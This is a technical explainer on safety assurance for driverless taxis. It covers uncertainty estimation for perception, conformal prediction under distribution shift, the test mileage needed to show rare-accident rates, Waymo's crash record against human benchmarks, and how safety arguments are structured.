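To check whether a detector's scores match its success rates, developers run it on labelled images and group detections with similar scores. If 800 of 1,000 detections with scores near 0.9 are correct, the network is overconfident there by ten percentage points. A common remedy is to divide every logit *z* by a constant that brings the scores closer to the success rates. But a detector that gave every detection the same score, equal to its overall success rate, would be perfectly calibrated even though its scores could not distinguish correct detections from incorrect ones. Scores that match success rates in daylight may also no longer match them in fog.

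An ensemble provides more information than a single network. Developers train several networks from different random starting points and compare their outputs. If five networks give a dim shape pedestrian scores of 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.2, the taxi should be cautious because they disagree, but the average of 0.62 doesn't show this. Monte Carlo dropout is a version that takes less computation, in which one network processes the same image repeatedly with random parts switched off. Agreement is less informative than disagreement, because networks trained on the same images share the same gaps. If no training image showed an overturned lorry, all five networks may overlook one.

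An uncertainty wrapper, an approach from the German research institute Fraunhofer IESE, estimates a neural network's uncertainty from outside the network. Developers group the test results by conditions that affect performance, such as rain or a dirty lens, and calculate a cautious upper limit on the failure rate for each group. The taxi's detector missed 2 of 9,900 pedestrians in ordinary light and 4 of 100 in low sun, which gives 95% upper limits of about 0.06% and 8.9%. The low-sun limit is high partly because there were so few tests in those conditions. On the road, the wrapper identifies the group that matches the current conditions and attaches that group's limit to the detector's output. It also estimates whether the tests covered the current conditions.

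### Conformal prediction and its guarantee

Conformal prediction replaces a single output with a set or region of possible outputs and guarantees how often it will contain the true value. Suppose the taxi predicts where a pedestrian will be in two seconds. Developers compare nine predictions with what happened and find errors of 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.6, 0.7, 0.9, 1.0, 1.2 and 1.5 metres. They want a circle around the next prediction that contains the pedestrian at least 90% of the time.

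With *n* errors and a tolerated miss rate δ, the method takes the *k*-th smallest error as the radius, where *k* is (*n* + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up. Here *k* is 10 × 0.9 = 9, so the radius is the largest error, 1.5 metres. The guarantee is:

P(next error ≤ radius) ≥ 1 − δ

For any prediction method, the proof requires only that the ten errors, nine old and one new, are exchangeable, meaning that every order is equally probable. The new error then has a one in ten chance of being the largest, and otherwise it falls within the circle.

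The 90% is an average over all the sets of errors that the developers might have collected, so coverage may be lower with the set they did collect. Long, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, tested this on 49,787 recorded trajectories of road vehicles and other agents. They predicted positions six seconds ahead by assuming constant speed and direction. In each of 1,000 trials, they set the radius from 1,000 trajectories and tested it on the rest. Coverage averaged 90.1%, but it reached 90% in only 55% of the trials. With that many trajectories, coverage varies by only about one percentage point, so most of the shortfalls must have been small. Increasing the average radius from 24.0 to 26.8 metres brought essentially every trial up to the target.

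The guarantee is also an average over situations. *Scaling Full Conformal Image Classifiers* (2026) warns that overall coverage does not imply coverage for subgroups. If the circle contains 92% of pedestrians in ordinary light and 52% in low sun, and low sun accounts for 5% of encounters, overall coverage is still 90%.

When the environment changes, exchangeability can no longer be assumed and the coverage guarantee no longer holds. If pedestrians started to run and every error doubled, only five of the nine errors would fit inside the 1.5-metre circle, which suggests coverage of around 56%. Long and colleagues found a similar effect when they set the radius using vehicles that drove straight and tested it on vehicles that turned, with coverage falling to 66.9%. In a separate experiment, they calibrated on clean photographs and tested on noisy ones. Coverage was 87% under the mildest noise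 and 50% under the heaviest. However, calibrating in Boston and testing in Singapore made almost no difference to the prediction errors. A new city may therefore matter less than a new manoeuvre in the same city, at least for this simple prediction method.

Developers can correct for a shift only if they state in advance how large a shift to allow for. With the allowances that Long and colleagues chose, coverage for turning vehicles recovered to between 90.5% and 96.9%, but the radius grew from about 20 metres to between 30 and 37 metres. A taxi that had to keep out of a circle that size would hardly move in a city, although a better prediction method would have smaller errors and so need a smaller circle. *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift* (Siahkali, Verma and Gupta, 2026) uses unlabelled data from the new environment instead. Its method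 reduces the loss of coverage on standard image collections, but it also produces larger prediction sets.

The taxi's own reactions can also cause a shift. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) shows that in groups of interacting machines, updating the safety margins can change how the machines behave and therefore change the errors. The guarantee behind the margins may then no longer hold. Pedestrians may likewise start to walk differently if the taxi keeps further away from them.

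### From an estimate to a manoeuvre

Suppose fog thickens while the taxi is driving at 60 km/h. It must first compare the visibility with the boundary of its ODD. According to Burton and McDermid, United Nations rules for automated vehicles require them to recognise this boundary and switch to a fallback when they fail. The visibility measurement is uncertain, so the taxi needs a margin. If the ODD ends at 60 metres of visibility and the sensor can read up to 25% too high, the taxi should treat a reading of 75 metres as the boundary.

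A self-driving taxi can replace doubtful values with safe ones. *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (2023) describes this design, which other engineers had proposed for self-driving cars, and gives the example of assuming the road is slippery when the estimate of tyre grip is too uncertain. Always assuming the worst would make the taxi too slow to be useful. Engineers at Fraunhofer IESE therefore vary how much uncertainty the vehicle accepts according to the risk of the situation (*Architectural patterns for handling runtime uncertainty of data-driven models in safety-critical perception*, 2022). It might accept a rough estimate on an empty road but not outside a school.

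Then the taxi slows down. Suppose that the fog has cut the distance at which the detector is reliable from 50 metres to 20. If the taxi takes half a second to react and then loses 20 km/h each second, it can stop within 20 metres only from about 45 km/h or less. It can also keep further away from other road users. Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Estimation for Automated Driving*, calculate the risk of a planned movement as its expected severity:

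risk = ∫ *s*(*z*) *p*(*z*) d*z*

Here *z* stands for the possible positions, directions and speeds of the vehicles, *p*(*z*) is their probability density, and *s*(*z*) is the severity of the resulting collision. The integral covers only values of *z* at which the vehicles collide. The less certain the taxi is of a cyclist's position, the more probability falls in the taxi's path, and a planner that limits this risk will leave more room. Slowing down also reduces severity, since a taxi at 45 km/h has 44% less kinetic energy than at 60 km/h. But the calculation includes only road users that the taxi has detected, so an undetected pedestrian adds nothing to the calculated risk.

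If the fog keeps thickening, the taxi carries out a minimal risk manoeuvre, which brings it to a stop where it will cause as little danger as possible. It might pull into a lay-by, or stop in its lane if there is nowhere better. Stopping on a fast road in fog risks a collision from behind, so the taxi has to begin the manoeuvre early enough to reach a safer place while its sensors still work. Beginning too readily is also a problem, because every false alarm leaves a stationary taxi in the traffic.

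### Computing confidence during valet parking

Two recent studies relate a learned component's performance to its surroundings. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025), in *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, studied a car that parks itself after the driver gets out. Its object detector must trigger the emergency brake when something is in the way.

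They began with a diagram of the car's abilities, such as detecting an obstacle, and the conditions on which each ability depends. Next they analysed how a collision with a pedestrian could happen, and turned the contributing conditions into ODD attributes with numerical limits. Heavy rain, for instance, means at least 0.77 centimetres an hour, and the thickest category of fog means visibility below 60 metres. They also used the analysis to structure a Bayesian network, with initial probabilities from experts. The network combines the present conditions with the quality of the training data, the adequacy of testing and the detector's own uncertainty, which they estimate with Monte Carlo dropout. As the car drives, it enters readings for weather, road type and speed into the network, which updates its confidence values.

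Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance demonstrated this in CARLA, a driving simulator, while a program changed the weather. They did not report how often the detector was right at each level of confidence, so it is unclear whether a value of 0.8 means it was right about 80% of the time. Another weakness is that one input, meant to measure how well a data set covers the relevant scenarios, is just the number of times such scenarios appear divided by the total number of samples. If rainy car parks were a relevant scenario, 10,000 images of the same one would get the maximum score.

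They also used simulation results to refine the limits of the ODD automatically, but a person needs to check the resulting rules. A car travelling at 60 km/h in light rain can match two of the published rules at once, one placing it inside the ODD and the other outside. A car that follows such rules could keep driving when it should stop.

### Estimating performance situation by situation

Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, started from results instead. They divide the ODD into situations, such as a clear day or a rainy night, and count a component's successes and failures in each. The counts can come from shadow mode, in which the component runs in a vehicle without influencing it. With *r* successes and *s* failures, the method computes:

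belief = *r* ÷ (*r* + *s* + 2)

disbelief = *s* ÷ (*r* + *s* + 2)

uncertainty = 2 ÷ (*r* + *s* + 2)

These three numbers add up to one and form a subjective opinion about whether the component will succeed. To get an expected success rate, the method adds half the uncertainty to the belief, unless the developers have a reason not to start from even odds.

Herd and colleagues tested a current object detector, YOLOv12, on the 10,000 validation images of a large collection of American driving scenes. The following table shows how well it found people.

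| Situation | People in the images | People found | Expected success rate | Uncertainty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All images together | 24,650 | 16,101 | 0.653 | 0.0001 |
| Clear, daytime | 4,242 | 2,758 | 0.650 | 0.0005 |
| Rainy, night | 375 | 218 | 0.581 | 0.0053 |
| Foggy, dawn or dusk | 22 | 5 | 0.250 | 0.0833 |

The figure for all images together does not show the result in fog. When Herd and colleagues weighted the situations by how often they occurred, the overall rate was still 0.653, but its uncertainty was about 21 times as large because it now reflected how little evidence there was for rare situations.

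Herd and colleagues treat foggy dawn and dusk as a situation that needs more testing before deployment, but the counts show that the detector is probably much worse in fog. With 5 successes in 22 results, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate is about 8% to 45%, all well below the overall rate. This interval assumes that the results are independent, but several of the people may have been in the same picture.

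A vehicle in operation cannot always identify its situation with certainty. If it estimates an 80% probability of fog and a 20% probability of clear weather, a failure adds 0.8 to the failure count for fog and 0.2 to the count for clear weather. Herd and colleagues also deliberately assigned evidence to the wrong situations. They found that, at realistic error rates, this blurred the differences between situations but did not change their order of risk. Misassigned evidence can still distort the estimates for rare situations. Suppose that 20 clear-weather results, 13 of them successes, are mistakenly counted as fog results. By the formulas above, the expected success rate in fog rises from 0.25 to 0.43 and the uncertainty falls from 0.083 to 0.045, so the estimate becomes less accurate but looks more certain.

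Defining situations more finely would describe the street better but leave less evidence for each one. Ten conditions with four possible values each make more than a million situations, most of which would have almost no data. The method also gives old results the same weight as new ones, so it reacts slowly to drift. Herd and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot account for situations that nobody has defined.

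### Unfamiliar inputs

All these estimates are least reliable for inputs unlike anything in the training or test data, which is when the taxi most needs a warning. In a common type of network, as an input moves in one direction away from the training data, the numbers *z* eventually grow roughly in proportion to the distance. The highest score then approaches 1, as it did when all the numbers doubled. A strange image can therefore get a higher score than an ordinary one.

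A detector that misses an object may produce no candidate detection, so a monitor of the detector's confidence has no score to check (*TRIM*, 2026). Calibration, ensembles of scores and conformal sets around detected objects all have this weakness.

Out-of-distribution detection is meant to recognise unfamiliar inputs directly. One method records the activity inside the network for each familiar category, fits a bell-shaped distribution to it, and raises an alarm when a new input produces activity far from all of these distributions. Researchers have adapted this method to object detectors, including ones that use laser scanners. *TRIM* reports from earlier work that, in these detectors, the first layers of the network are more informative than the last because they preserve more spatial detail. *TRIM*, published in October 2026, monitors such activity over time. Because these methods use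 the network's internal activity, they can raise an alarm even when the detector has reported nothing.

Monitors can still raise mostly false alarms, because the important cases are rare. Suppose one image in 10,000 is dangerously unfamiliar, and a monitor catches 95% of those and raises a false alarm on 1% of the others. In a million images, it would catch 95 of the 100 unfamiliar ones and raise 9,999 false alarms, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred would be real. At 30 images a second, it would raise a false alarm every three or four seconds. Developers can require several alarms in a row before the taxi reacts, but this delays the reaction and helps little if a harmless new object, such as a bus in an unusual colour, stays in view.

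*Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* (2026) concludes that better calibration cannot reveal a hazard that the model does not represent. It recommends that when the evidence no longer supports a model's assumptions, the system should revise the model, gather more sensor data, or refrain from acting on its output. This is good advice when the taxi can detect that its assumptions are in doubt, but otherwise it needs protection that does not depend on the same model, such as a laser scanner that triggers braking for any solid object in the road. Because the scanner cannot tell a plastic bag from a stone, the developers would have to decide how much unnecessary braking to accept.

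## What test and operating records can show about rare accidents

A driverless taxi can go for months without hurting anyone and still be more dangerous than a human driver, because human drivers seldom hurt anyone either. The rarer the accident, the more driving it takes to tell which is safer.

### How far a taxi has to drive

Suppose that collisions happen independently of each other, at a constant average rate of *r* per kilometre. The number of collisions in a distance *d* then follows a Poisson distribution, and the probability of having none is:

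P(no collision in *d*) = e^(−*rd*)

The company wants to claim that the taxi's rate is no higher than *r*. A taxi with a rate of exactly *r* would complete the distance without a collision with this probability, and a worse taxi would do so less often. For 95% confidence, the company makes *d* long enough to bring the probability down to 5%:

*d* = −ln(0.05) ÷ *r* ≈ 3.00 ÷ *r*

In a German example, human drivers have one collision every 3.85 million km. The taxi must drive about 11.5 million km without a collision to show that it is at least as good. If it has one collision along the way, it must drive until the probability of at most one collision at the human rate falls to 5%, so e^(−*rd*)(1 + *rd*) = 0.05. This gives *rd* ≈ 4.74, or about 18 million km.

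The company has to choose between these two tests before it starts. Suppose it plans for 11.5 million km, has a collision, and then carries on to 18 million km. This gives a taxi exactly at the limit two chances to pass, and raises its probability of passing from 5% to about 7.6%. Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, warn against extending a test this way. Sequential tests allow it, but they need stopping rules strict enough to keep the same guarantee.

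ISO 21448 contains the same formula for zero collisions. Betschinske and colleagues point out that the standard sets no confidence level and that its example uses 67%, which would reduce the German distance to about 4.3 million km. At 99%, the distance would be 17.7 million km.

The 95% limits how often an inadequate taxi would pass the test. It doesn't mean that a taxi that has passed is 95% likely to be adequate. Good taxis would also often fail. One with half the human collision rate would complete 11.5 million km without a collision only 22% of the time, and even one with a tenth of the human rate would fail about one time in four.

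The distances are far longer for deaths. In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, calculated how far a fleet would have to drive. People in the field still quote their results, which *The State of Modeling, Simulation, and Data Utilization within Industry* (2019) reproduces. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it was no worse. Estimating its death rate to within 20% would require about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles. Showing a 20% improvement over human drivers would take 11 billion miles. A hundred cars driving non-stop at 25 miles an hour would need about 12 years to cover 275 million miles and 500 years to cover 11 billion.

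Others had made similar estimates before. *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes* (2020) cites one by Smith of 300 million miles for fatal crashes, at 99% confidence. More common outcomes require far fewer miles. By Kalra and Paddock's figures, 3.9 million miles without a reported injury would be enough to show that a vehicle matches human drivers on injuries.

Fleets have since grown. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, now drives more than 4 million miles a week, according to CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026). At that pace it would drive 275 million miles in about 16 months, but 11 billion miles would take more than 50 years.

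### When the record stops applying

The formula assumes a constant accident rate, driving that represents later use, and a system that stays the same. Real taxis meet these assumptions only roughly.

Suppose 5% of the 11.5 million km were driven in rain. The company then has about 580,000 collision-free kilometres in rain, which by the same formula support a claim of no more than one collision per 190,000 km. That may be enough in a dry city, where the cars seldom drive in rain. In a rainy city, the company would be relying on a claim twenty times weaker than it thinks. This mismatch is part of what Burton and Herd call the assurance gap.

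Moving to a new city also changes the human crash rate that a system is compared with. By Waymo's estimates, human drivers are involved in 1.95 injury crashes per million miles on the Phoenix streets it serves and 6.71 on those in San Francisco. A taxi with two such crashes per million miles would be close to the human average in Phoenix but far better than average in San Francisco. The rate also depends on the type of road. *MTBF Model for AVs* (2022) cites official figures of 19,980 accidents with severe or fatal injuries on German motorways in 2019, over 252.8 billion km. That is one per 12.7 million km, so a motorway pilot would need about 38 million km without such an accident to support a claim that it does at least as well. Those motorway kilometres would not support the same claim for a taxi in Berlin.

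Software updates raise the question of whether the old kilometres count at all. Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, discuss evidence from an earlier version of a system and suggest weighing it with a measure due to Kemeny and Oppenheim:

(P(*e* | *c*) − P(*e* | not *c*)) ÷ (P(*e* | *c*) + P(*e* | not *c*))

Here *e* is the evidence and *c* is the claim. Suppose the claim is that the taxi is ten times better than human drivers, and the alternative is that it is exactly at the limit. A clean record of 11.5 million km has a probability of 0.74 in the first case and 0.05 in the second, so the measure is about 0.87. Suppose the company then replaces the pedestrian detector. If the old record was equally likely whether or not the new detector is good, the measure is zero, and the old record provides no evidence about the new detector.

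Most updates are smaller than that, and discarding all earlier driving data after each update would be excessive. But Betschinske and colleagues caution that even small changes can alter a system's behaviour considerably. If a fleet covers 4 million miles a week and gets new software every eight weeks, each version drives 32 million miles. If only those miles counted, a company would have enough data to judge each version's injury rate but not its death rate.

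### Starting from prior belief

Bayesian inference takes into account what the company knew about the taxi before the test, which the plain formula leaves out. The assessor starts with a prior, which is a probability for each possible collision rate, and multiplies each one by the likelihood, the probability of the observed record at that rate. The assessor then rescales the products so that they add up to one. The result is the posterior, which does give the probability that the taxi is good enough.

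Using Bayesian methods does not in itself reduce the driving required. A flat prior, which treats all rates as equally likely, leads to the same 11.5 million km. Jeffreys' prior, another standard choice for someone who claims to know nothing, puts more weight on rates near zero and requires only about 7.4 million km. Because the choice of prior alone can cut the distance by a third, Betschinske and colleagues recommend the flat prior unless the assessor can justify a different one.

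In conservative Bayesian inference, which Lorenzo Strigini, Xingyu Zhao and colleagues have applied to autonomous vehicles, the assessor states only a partial belief instead of a full prior, for example that the taxi's rate is at most ε with probability θ. Many priors fit that statement, and the method uses whichever gives the least favourable answer.

When the record is free of collisions, that prior is easy to find. All the belief in a good taxi goes on ε, the worst rate that counts as good, because it makes a clean record least likely. All the remaining belief goes just above *p*, the highest acceptable rate, because a taxi that is only barely unacceptable is the most likely to get through the test. The posterior probability that the taxi is acceptable is then at least:

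θe^(−ε*d*) ÷ (θe^(−ε*d*) + (1 − θ)e^(−*pd*))

In the German example, *p* is one collision per 3.85 million km. Let ε be one per 38.5 million km, a rate ten times lower. If the assessor is already 90% confident that the taxi's collision rate is no higher than ε, 3.2 million km without a collision raises the probability that the taxi is acceptable to 95%. Reaching 95% takes 12.6 million km if the prior confidence is 50%, and 22 million km if it is 10%. The method therefore requires less driving than the plain formula only if the assessor's prior confidence is at least 56%.

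It also requires more driving after a collision than the plain formula does. With only the belief above, the least favourable prior could give a good taxi a collision rate of zero, so a single collision would rule out the possibility that the taxi is good. The assessor therefore has to add a floor, the lowest collision rate that any taxi could achieve. If the floor is one collision per 385 million km and the prior confidence is 90%, the taxi needs about 21 million km with one collision, compared with 18 million by the plain formula.

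The required distance depends on the 90%, which has to come from something other than the test drive, such as the quality of the design or the record of an earlier model. Putting a number on confidence in an engineering argument is difficult, and Betschinske and colleagues found no standard way to turn knowledge of earlier vehicles into a prior without adding uncertainty that nobody can measure. The conservative version has the advantage of expressing the disputed judgement as one visible number. A regulator who thinks 90% is too generous can use 60% instead, which changes the distance to 10.9 million km.

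### Extrapolating from near misses

Near misses are much more common than collisions, and analysts can use extreme value theory to estimate the rate of collisions from near misses. Hydrologists use this branch of statistics to estimate the size of a thousand-year flood from decades of river levels.

Engineers first choose a measure of how close an encounter came to a collision. One is time to collision, the time left before impact if neither party changes speed or direction. They record the lowest value in each encounter and keep those below a threshold, say one second. For a high enough threshold, the theory says that the amounts by which encounters pass it follow approximately a generalised Pareto distribution:

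P(passing the threshold by more than *x*) = (1 + ξ*x* ÷ σ)^(−1/ξ)

The scale σ describes the size of a typical near miss, and the shape ξ describes how quickly near misses become rarer as they get more severe. When ξ is zero, the formula becomes e^(−*x*/σ). A collision is an encounter that passes the threshold by the whole second.

Suppose the taxi has one near miss every 1,000 km and σ is 0.1 seconds. If ξ is zero, about one near miss in 22,000 becomes a collision, so the taxi has one collision per 22 million km, far better than the human figure of one per 3.85 million. If ξ is 0.1, it has one per million km, far worse than the human figure. If ξ is −0.1, collisions are impossible under the formula. To estimate ξ to within ±0.1, the engineers would need roughly 380 near misses, or 380,000 km of driving. That is only 3% of the distance in the plain test, but a margin of 0.1 leaves all three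 values of ξ possible, so they would need considerably more driving.

A more basic assumption is that collisions are extreme cases of the process that causes near misses. This is plausible for a taxi that sees a cyclist and brakes a little late. But a taxi that never detects the cyclist doesn't brake at all, and its collisions may have little in common with its near misses. Betschinske and colleagues rate the method as easy to quantify but its validity as ranging from poor to good.

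### Testing the parts

Developers can also reduce the test driving they need by breaking an accident down into steps. Suppose the taxi sometimes brakes for no reason, and the car behind might hit it. If a car is following closely in one in ten of these cases, and its driver fails to react in one in five of those, then one false braking in 50 causes a collision. The company can then test for a rate of false braking 50 times higher than the acceptable rate of collisions, which takes 230,000 km of driving instead of 11.5 million. But both fractions have to be right for this taxi. If it brakes falsely mostly in dense traffic, a car will be close behind it more often than one time in ten.

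BMW's Personal Pilot L3 drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h while the driver looks away from the road. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* uses the term "Approval Trap" for trying to prove safety by driving the finished car. BMW's engineers instead measured the uncertainty of individual components and combined these uncertainties in simulations of hazardous scenarios.

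A simplified example in the paper shows where the saving comes from. A car has a camera, a laser scanner and a radar, and brakes if at least two of them detect a pedestrian. In 1,000 encounters they miss 0, 1 and 2 pedestrians respectively. Starting from a flat prior, the estimated miss probabilities are 1/1,002, 2/1,002 and 3/1,002. Braking fails when two or more sensors miss the same pedestrian, so if they fail independently the probability is:

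*p* = *p*₁*p*₂ + *p*₁*p*₃ + *p*₂*p*₃ − 2*p*₁*p*₂*p*₃ ≈ 0.000011

Testing the complete system without looking inside it would take about 100,000 successful stops to reach the same estimate, so the design reduces the data needed by a factor of about 100.

But this approach needs less testing only because it assumes that the sensors fail independently, and 1,000 encounters are far too few to check that assumption. If heavy spray blinds two sensors at once in one encounter in 10,000, the system's failure probability is about ten times the estimate, yet there is a 90% chance that the 1,000 encounters include no such case. To show from joint data alone that two sensors fail together in no more than one encounter in 100,000, the company would need about 300,000 encounters without a joint failure, which is more than testing the complete system would have taken.

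The BMW framework includes a separate analysis of dependent failures, and the paper states that its example favors clarity over realism. Engineers can also argue for independence on physical grounds, since a radar doesn't fail in fog for the same reasons as a camera. Such an argument about how the system works can be good, but the reduction in testing is only as reliable as the argument. Betschinske and colleagues reviewed ten ways to reduce road testing, including all of those above, and concluded that every one had substantial gaps and none could fully replace driving on real roads.

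### Driverless taxis against human drivers

Waymo has the largest record so far. By the end of June 2026, its taxis had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo compares the number of crashes they had, whoever was at fault, with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas.

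| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected for human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79% to 85% |

The counts follow from Waymo's published differences and percentages, and the intervals do not include uncertainty in the human figures. The most serious outcome has the widest interval because it is based on three crashes. Waymo counts a crash as serious only once it has a police report confirming this, so late reports could raise the count. Three more serious crashes would reduce the improvement from 95% to 90%.

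Waymo's taxis had 93% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than expected, and 86% fewer involving cyclists. At junctions, they had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles, against 404 expected. Rear-end injury crashes were only 48% below the expected number, and they make up almost half of the taxis' injury crashes.

The human benchmark depends on many choices. Waymo starts with police records and mileage data for passenger vehicles in the same counties, excludes freeways, and gives more weight to the areas where its taxis drive most. It counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes, because a crash between two cars involves two human drivers but usually only one Waymo. Nationally, there were 1.9 crashes but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles in 2022, so comparing Waymo's rate with the first figure makes its crash rate relative to human drivers look nearly twice as high as it should.

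Waymo also assumes, based on a national estimate, that 32% of human injury crashes are not reported to the police, though it concedes that under-reporting may differ between cities. Without this correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%, which doesn't change the conclusion. Waymo doesn't correct the other two outcomes for under-reporting, which probably favours the human drivers.

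### What the critics say

One objection is that Waymo is assessing its own safety record. Its employees also wrote the main journal papers, including Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, which covered 56.7 million miles. Waymo answers that the papers were peer reviewed and that anyone can download the data and repeat the analysis.

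An independent check is more convincing. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a non-profit funded by American insurers, published one in July 2026. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the crash narratives that companies must file with the federal government and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police. By this standard, Waymo's driverless cars crashed 68% less often per mile than human drivers in the same areas and years. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 and 4.06 crashes per million miles, over roughly 50 million miles. Waymo's cars ran into the back of other vehicles 91% less often, but other vehicles ran into them only 40% less often.

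The results varied a lot between cities. ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026) reports reductions of 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and 35% in San Francisco. In Austin the rate was slightly higher than for human drivers, which IIHS attributed to the small number of miles. Waymo's own figure for San Francisco is a 90% reduction in injury crashes. The two San Francisco figures are for different outcomes and years, but anyone who quotes one should know about the other.

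*IIHS权威认证！Waymo自动驾驶事故率比人类低68%* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, lists limitations that IIHS pointed out. Half of Waymo's crashes happened on streets with speed limits below 25 miles an hour, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes, and crashes on slow streets are milder. Waymo's weighting by area only partly corrects for this, because the same neighbourhood can have both fast and slow roads. Waymo also had a larger share of its crashes in the dark than human drivers did. This could be a weakness in the taxis, or they may drive more at night. Waymo says it can't adjust for the time of day because public mileage data are annual averages.

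Waymo's cars also carried no passengers for nearly half of their miles, so nobody inside could be injured on those miles. Waymo replies that it counts injuries to anyone in the crash, including people outside the taxi, and that its airbags deploy even when the car is empty. The second point is a good one because airbag crashes fell by the same 82% as injury crashes, which would be surprising if empty seats explained much of the improvement.

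Many people would prefer a stricter benchmark than the average for human drivers, which includes people who are drunk, tired or in old cars. Waymo says that the average is the right benchmark for measuring its effect on safety today, and that nobody has reliable mileage for sober, attentive drivers. Insurance claims allow a partly stricter comparison. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a study of 25.3 million Waymo miles in which injury claims were 92% lower than for all human-driven cars and 90% lower than for the newest ones. So the age of the cars explains little of the difference, although the study can't separate out drunk drivers.

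Professional drivers can also serve as a benchmark. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) cites an estimate that human ride-hail drivers have one crash with a meaningful risk of injury every 85,027 miles. That is almost 12 per million miles, about three times the human rate in the IIHS study, mostly because the estimate includes every impact at 5 miles an hour or more. A benchmark based on professional drivers can therefore have a higher crash rate than one based on a wider group of drivers if it uses a broader definition of a crash.

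Waymo's totals also mix many versions of its software. Waymo argues that smaller groups would give weaker statistics and that recent miles make up most of the total. The early results agree with the later ones. According to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), the first such study found 80% fewer injury crashes over 7.1 million miles, less than 3% of today's total. That makes a large decline in safety unlikely, but an average over 271 million miles might not reveal a bad update that ran for a few weeks. Waymo says the comparison doesn't establish whether a new version is safe enough to release, a question it addresses in its safety case.

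### What is still too rare to judge

A new city's record can prove little about rare accidents. In Atlanta, Waymo's taxis drove 8.6 million miles without a serious-injury crash, which Waymo's table lists as a 100% reduction. Average human drivers would be expected to have about 1.9 such crashes over that distance, and would have none about 15% of the time. Waymo also has too few freeway miles for a comparison, and its present cities get little snow.

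Deaths are still too rare to compare rates, even across the whole fleet, so Waymo doesn't report them separately. At the national rate that Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would have had about three deaths in 271 million miles. The comparison is rough, because the national rate includes freeways and counts people killed, whereas Waymo counts vehicles in crashes. A fleet with half the national death rate would average one or two deaths over that distance, which is too close to three to tell the two rates apart by counting.

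Waymo has tried to fill the gap by reconstructing fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulating its own system in place of each driver. The system avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is useful evidence that the taxis would prevent many of the deaths that human drivers cause. However, the reconstructions include only crashes that humans had, so they leave out any fatal crashes that only a driverless taxi would cause.

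## Doubts about the argument and its evidence

Waymo's simulations could mislead even if they are all accurate, because they leave out some crashes. *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes a similar problem from the Second World War. The US Army Air Force wanted to know where to add armour to its planes, and had counted the bullet holes in those that returned from missions. The fuselage had 1.73 holes per square foot and the engines only 1.11, which seemed to favour armouring the fuselage. The statistician Abraham Wald advised armouring the engines instead, because the count included only planes that had survived, and the missing engine holes were probably in planes that had crashed.

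The counts were correct, but they showed where a plane could take damage and still fly home. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore want developers to write two claims, one for what they measured and one for how they interpret it. For the taxi, the first claim would be about the detector's miss rate in the test and the second about its miss rate in the city.

### Context, evidence and inference

*A New Approach to Creating Clear Safety Arguments* (Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues, 2011) distinguishes three kinds of assertion in a safety argument. Each can be wrong even if every test result is true.

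An asserted context is a claim that the stated conditions and assumptions suit the argument. C1 limits the taxi to daylight. Suppose the developers define daylight as the time between sunrise and sunset, and one route has a crossing under a railway bridge that is nearly dark at noon. The detector's daylight scores are correct but don't apply under the bridge.

An asserted solution is a claim that an item of evidence is good enough for its purpose. Hawkins and colleagues list ways software tests can fall short. For example, the test cases may not capture the requirement, or the testers may have tested the wrong version. If the results in Sn1 come from version 4.1 of the detector and the taxis run version 4.2, the test report is accurate but describes different software.

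An asserted inference is a claim that the smaller goals are enough to establish the larger one. G2 covers pedestrians at the crossing who are visible to the detector from 50 metres away, and G3 covers stopping after such a detection. Neither covers a man who steps onto the crossing when the taxi is 20 metres away. At 60 km/h, with a reaction time of half a second, the taxi needs about 33 metres to stop. G2 and G3 can therefore both be true while G1 is false.

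Hawkins and colleagues mark the link for each such assertion with a small black rectangle, called an assurance claim point, and write a separate confidence argument for it. The main argument then covers only the taxi and its hazards, and the confidence arguments cover things like test plans, tools and labelling. When developers mix the two, the argument tends to become long and rambling, with material added "just in case", and reviewers overlook the gaps. SCSC included a version of this idea in its 2021 edition of GSN as "argument claim points".

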